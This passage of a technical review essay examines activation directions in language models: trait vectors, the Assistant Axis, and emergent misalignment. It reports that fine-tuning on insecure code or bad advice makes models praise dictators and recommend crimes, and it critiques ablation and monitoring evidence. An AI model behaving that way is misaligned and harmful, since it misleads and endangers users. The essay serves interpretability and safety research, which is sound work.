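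Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five dimension, the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Adding the outgoing vector to Qwen2.5-7B raised the model's score for that trait from 45 to 98 out of 100. Such a result shows that a vector affects its trait, but the vector may also affect other traits.

### Why calm and dependable look alike

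Feng and colleagues found a cosine of 0.751 between the calm and dependable vectors. They attribute the similarity to a stereotype in the training text, which tends to describe calm people as steady and reliable. The model might instead use one concept, something like steadiness, for both traits. A third possibility is that the extraction prompts overlap, since a prompt that discourages calm may produce frantic, disorganised answers that also look careless.

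Even two perpendicular directions can give this cosine. Let c and d be perpendicular unit vectors for calm and dependability, and suppose that prompting for either trait also changes the other by a fraction k. The extracted vectors are then c + kd and d + kc, and their cosine is

2k / (1 + k²)

This equals 0.751 when k is about 0.45, so the reported cosine would result if each set of prompts moved the other trait a little under half as much as its own trait.

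The model's default behaviour may add to the similarity between the calm and dependability vectors. Without steering, Qwen scored 96 for calm and 94 for dependability, so answers expressing either trait were probably close to its ordinary ones. The two vectors would then share an endpoint, which would raise their cosine, as the shared neutral baseline did for emotions.

There is good evidence that trait directions follow the associations people make between traits. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used millions of ratings of fictional characters to measure which of 385 traits people see as going together. They then extracted a direction for each trait from Qwen2.5-7B. The relationships between the directions had a correlation of 0.77 with those in the human ratings, and 0.71 after they removed pairs that people treat as near-synonyms.

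Some of this agreement may come from Feng and colleagues' prompts, which asked the model to play characters with extreme ratings on each trait. If people rate the same characters as both calm and dependable, the directions for those two traits may be similar because they come from the same characters. On a subset of 220 traits, using prompts without characters' names lowered the correlation from 0.775 to 0.635, so the names account for some of the match but not most of it. The remaining match makes it less likely that the agreement is only an accident of the prompts, but it is consistent with either a learned association or a single shared concept.

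Directions extracted for the same trait with different characters had an average cosine of 0.595, while directions for different traits averaged 0.003. Each trait is a scale, such as cowardly to brave, and reversing the scale reverses its vector. Positive and negative cosines therefore cancel in the second average, so an average near zero doesn't show that most traits are nearly perpendicular. Two principal components accounted for 37% and 22% of the variance among the trait vectors. If the vectors have similar lengths, the typical cosine between them, ignoring its sign, must be at least √(0.37² + 0.22²), or about 0.43.

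Steering could help distinguish the calm vector from the dependable one. Adding the vectors reveals little because both trait scores are already near their maximum, but subtracting each vector lowers its own trait's score, to 55 for calm and 69 for dependability. One could therefore subtract the calm vector and measure how much the dependability score falls. Feng and colleagues don't report that test, but they ran a similar one on nervous and careless, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.601. Adding the nervous vector with a coefficient of 2 raised the nervous score from 13 to 97 and the careless score only from 3 to 18.

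That is much less carelessness than we would expect from the cosine. If the two vectors have similar lengths, adding twice the nervous vector also adds about 1.2 times the careless vector, and adding the careless vector once raised the careless score to 84. The rest of the nervous vector must have counteracted most of that effect, so the two vectors are not interchangeable for steering.

The first step in separating the explanations for the high cosine between the calm and dependable vectors is to hold the text constant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) does this by having the model read the same response after two different system prompts, so that only the description of the speaker changes. If the vectors still have a high cosine when computed this way, differences in the written answers can't be the cause.

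The next step is to vary the traits independently, with equal numbers of prompts for all four combinations, including calm but careless characters and nervous but dependable ones. This removes k from the extracted vectors, so if the traits have separate directions, the vectors should be nearly perpendicular. If the cosine instead stays close to each vector's split-half agreement, a shared concept is the better explanation, and subtracting either vector should reduce both traits by similar amounts.

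### The Assistant Axis

Chat models normally play the character of a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved away from that character. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that expressed the role to get its vector. For some roles they computed two vectors, one for full role-play and one for answers in which the model still called itself an AI.

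One version of the axis was the first principal component of the role vectors, which runs from fantastical characters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The other was the model's mean activation when answering as itself, minus the mean of the vectors for full role-play. The cosine similarity between the two versions was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer.

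That is far above chance, but the two constructions don't give the same vector. Lu and colleagues still found them equally effective in their interventions. They recommend the difference of means because, in another model, the first principal component of the roles might represent something else.

Axes from different models can't be compared directly by cosine, so Lu and colleagues measured the cosine between each role vector and the first component of its own model, then correlated these values across models. Every correlation was above 0.92, so the roles fall in nearly the same order along the first component in all three models.

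The models received the same role descriptions and questions, which must account for some of their agreement on the first component. But the shared prompts didn't make the other components agree as closely. On the second component, Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.89, while Gemma's correlation with either was below 0.61. Gemma's third component was almost unrelated to theirs. The strong agreement on the first component is therefore good evidence that the models represent a similar distinction.

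The base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant, gave nearly identical components. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the axis exists before that training. However, the base model was given the chat model's answers, so the match shows that it distinguishes the same characters in the same text, but not that it defaults to the assistant.

### Misalignment from bad advice

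Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data can make it misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original case, models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Training on bad medical, risky financial or reckless extreme sports advice has similar effects.

Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that these models converge on one misalignment direction. They extracted a difference-of-means direction from each fine-tuned model and found that the cosines between directions from models trained on different data were mostly above 0.8. They also took a direction from one fine-tuned model and ablated it in the others, which reduced misalignment there too. According to Nadaf, ablating the convergent direction cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25% in one case. The cross-model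 ablation is stronger evidence than the cosines because it shows that the other models depended on the direction.

Nadaf found a similar convergence in Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how fine-tuning shifted its activations. After removing a component common to all the shifts, the shifts of the three models trained on advice had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random modifications of the same size. Those modifications are a much better baseline than random vectors, which had a chance similarity of 0.014.

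The shared structure may exist before any fine-tuning. In the original model, Nadaf compared reckless and cautious descriptions of a speaker in medicine, finance, sport and code, and extracted a four-dimensional subspace for each domain. On average, the subspaces shared 51% of their squared length, compared with less than 0.1% for random subspaces. But much of that overlap could come from using similar descriptions of the speaker in every domain. Subspaces for differences in style overlapped even more, at 80%.

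The interventions provide stronger evidence. When Nadaf projected out the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The result didn't change when Nadaf first took out the part of the subspace along the assistant direction. This makes it less likely that removing the subspace worked only by damaging the model's usual character, which was a concern because the subspace had an average cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction.

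Projection during training also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have prevented the model from representing a bad character at all. Ablating the subspace after training removed only about 36% of the misalignment, so the fine-tuned model also uses something outside this subspace.

### Misalignment from code

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the convergence extends beyond similar training data. They extracted misalignment directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. To separate topic from format, they also rewrote some of the datasets as code. For example, a question about blood donation became a function that decides whether someone can donate.

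| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
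| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In Qwen, the cosine was still 0.80 when the topic changed from medicine to taste in music and art, but it fell to 0.46 when the topic stayed medical and the format changed. High cosines between advice-trained models may therefore be partly due to the conversational format of their training data.

Noise could account for some of the low values. Changing the format cut misalignment by about half on average, and a model with few misaligned answers gives a poor estimate of their mean. If the medical direction had a reliability of 0.9 and its code version 0.3, even a perfect underlying match would give a cosine of only √(0.9 × 0.3), or 0.52. Split-half agreement for each direction would show how much of the drop is noise. Noise doesn't explain the last row well, though, because it should pull a positive cosine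 towards zero without making it negative at every layer.

Li and colleagues also tried ablating one fine-tuned model's misalignment direction in another. The version of Olmo trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced that rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

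This is strong evidence that the two directions aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they represent opposite concepts. They are almost perpendicular, so ablating the code direction should barely change the coordinate along the medical direction at that layer. The increase may instead come from setting the code coordinate to zero, which could be an unusual value. Ablating a random direction, or setting the code coordinate to its average, would test this.

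Li and colleagues prefer to explain emergent misalignment by distance from the training data. They measured how far each test prompt's activation in the original model was from the average for the training prompts. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so they overstate how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt.

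When Li and colleagues instead told models to be evil in the system prompt, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. But the correlation varied widely between models, from 0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo, which was close to Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. More importantly, the correlation measures which prompts lead to misaligned answers, not how the model represents misalignment. A model could use the same direction for all its misaligned answers and still activate it more on prompts that resemble its training data.

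There is good evidence for a shared direction among models fine-tuned on advice or ordinary conversation. Li and colleagues' measurements agree with the high cosines reported earlier for these models, and Soligo and colleagues showed that ablation transfers between them. For models fine-tuned on code, Li and colleagues showed that the direction is not shared in at least some cases. A single direction taken from an advice-trained model should therefore not be the only monitor for misalignment from every kind of training.

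### Whether similar directions come from the same attention heads

Two fine-tuned models could have similar misalignment directions but compute them with different components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activation towards the misalignment direction.

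Three of the 368 heads considered ranked in the top five in all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001. But the rankings aren't entirely independent, because all three misalignment directions came from the same 50 pairs of responses written by the medical model. A head that responds strongly to any fine-tuning on advice might also appear on every list.

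The effects on behaviour make the overlap more convincing. While each model generated answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

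They also transferred the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, the transferred outputs affected the target model's preference for misaligned answers 59% to 119% as much as its own outputs did. These results suggest that the heads function similarly in all three models. However, the tests used only nine prompts, and the medical model still gave misaligned answers fairly often after they replaced all five of its top heads.

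In a control model fine-tuned on benign medical data, replacing the outputs of the five heads from the medical model hardly changed the preference between aligned and misaligned answers. The heads therefore seem to matter more after harmful training than after medical training in general.

Still, as with the shared refusal circuits, using the same heads doesn't prove that the models use the same variable. The experiment also doesn't address Li and colleagues' challenge, because all three models were trained on advice. Repeating the experiment with a model trained on code would show whether these heads still matter when the misalignment directions differ.

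### A crosscoder latent and two persona vectors

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each latent has one activation shared by both models but a separate decoder vector for each model, so comparing the decoder vectors can show what fine-tuning changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that gives extra weight to differences between the models.

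One latent stood out in Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The texts that activated it most included sexual role-play, manipulation and cryptocurrency speculation. Steering with it increased misalignment in both the original and the fine-tuned model. Kassem and colleagues then compared its decoder vector with persona vectors made by Chen and colleagues' method and found cosine similarities of 0.171 with a toxic persona and 0.175 with a refusal persona.

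They conclude that the latent aligns with known persona representations. Earlier work found latents with cosines close to 0.4, and they suggest that their latent's cosine is lower because it combines several kinds of misaligned behaviour that other latents represent separately.

The cosines are evidence of some relation between the latent and the persona vectors. In 3,584 dimensions, 0.17 is about ten standard deviations above chance, and the largest of 17,920 random cosines would typically be only about 0.07. This latent also had the highest cosine with the persona vectors of any in the crosscoder, even though Kassem and colleagues chose it by a different criterion. But each persona vector accounts for only about 3% of the latent's squared length. The latent is also no closer to the toxic persona than to the refusal persona, so the cosines are poor evidence that it represents toxicity in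 particular.

Combining several behaviours is unlikely to explain such low values by itself. An equal sum would need about 34 perpendicular directions to have a cosine as low as 0.171 with each. When Kassem and colleagues trained a larger crosscoder, the main latents split into only about six related ones. An equal sum of six perpendicular directions would have a cosine of 0.41 with each.

The persona vector for toxicity is also an average over many answers, so a latent for broad misalignment might match it better than a narrow latent would. Comparing each of the six latents with the persona vectors would test the explanation. If it is right, at least some of the six should have much higher cosines with the persona vectors than the original latent does.

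The latent and the toxic persona vector may still have similar effects on behaviour. One could test this by steering with each at matched levels of disruption and comparing the kinds of harmful answers they produce. One could also ablate the persona vector in the fine-tuned model and check whether steering with the latent still causes misalignment.
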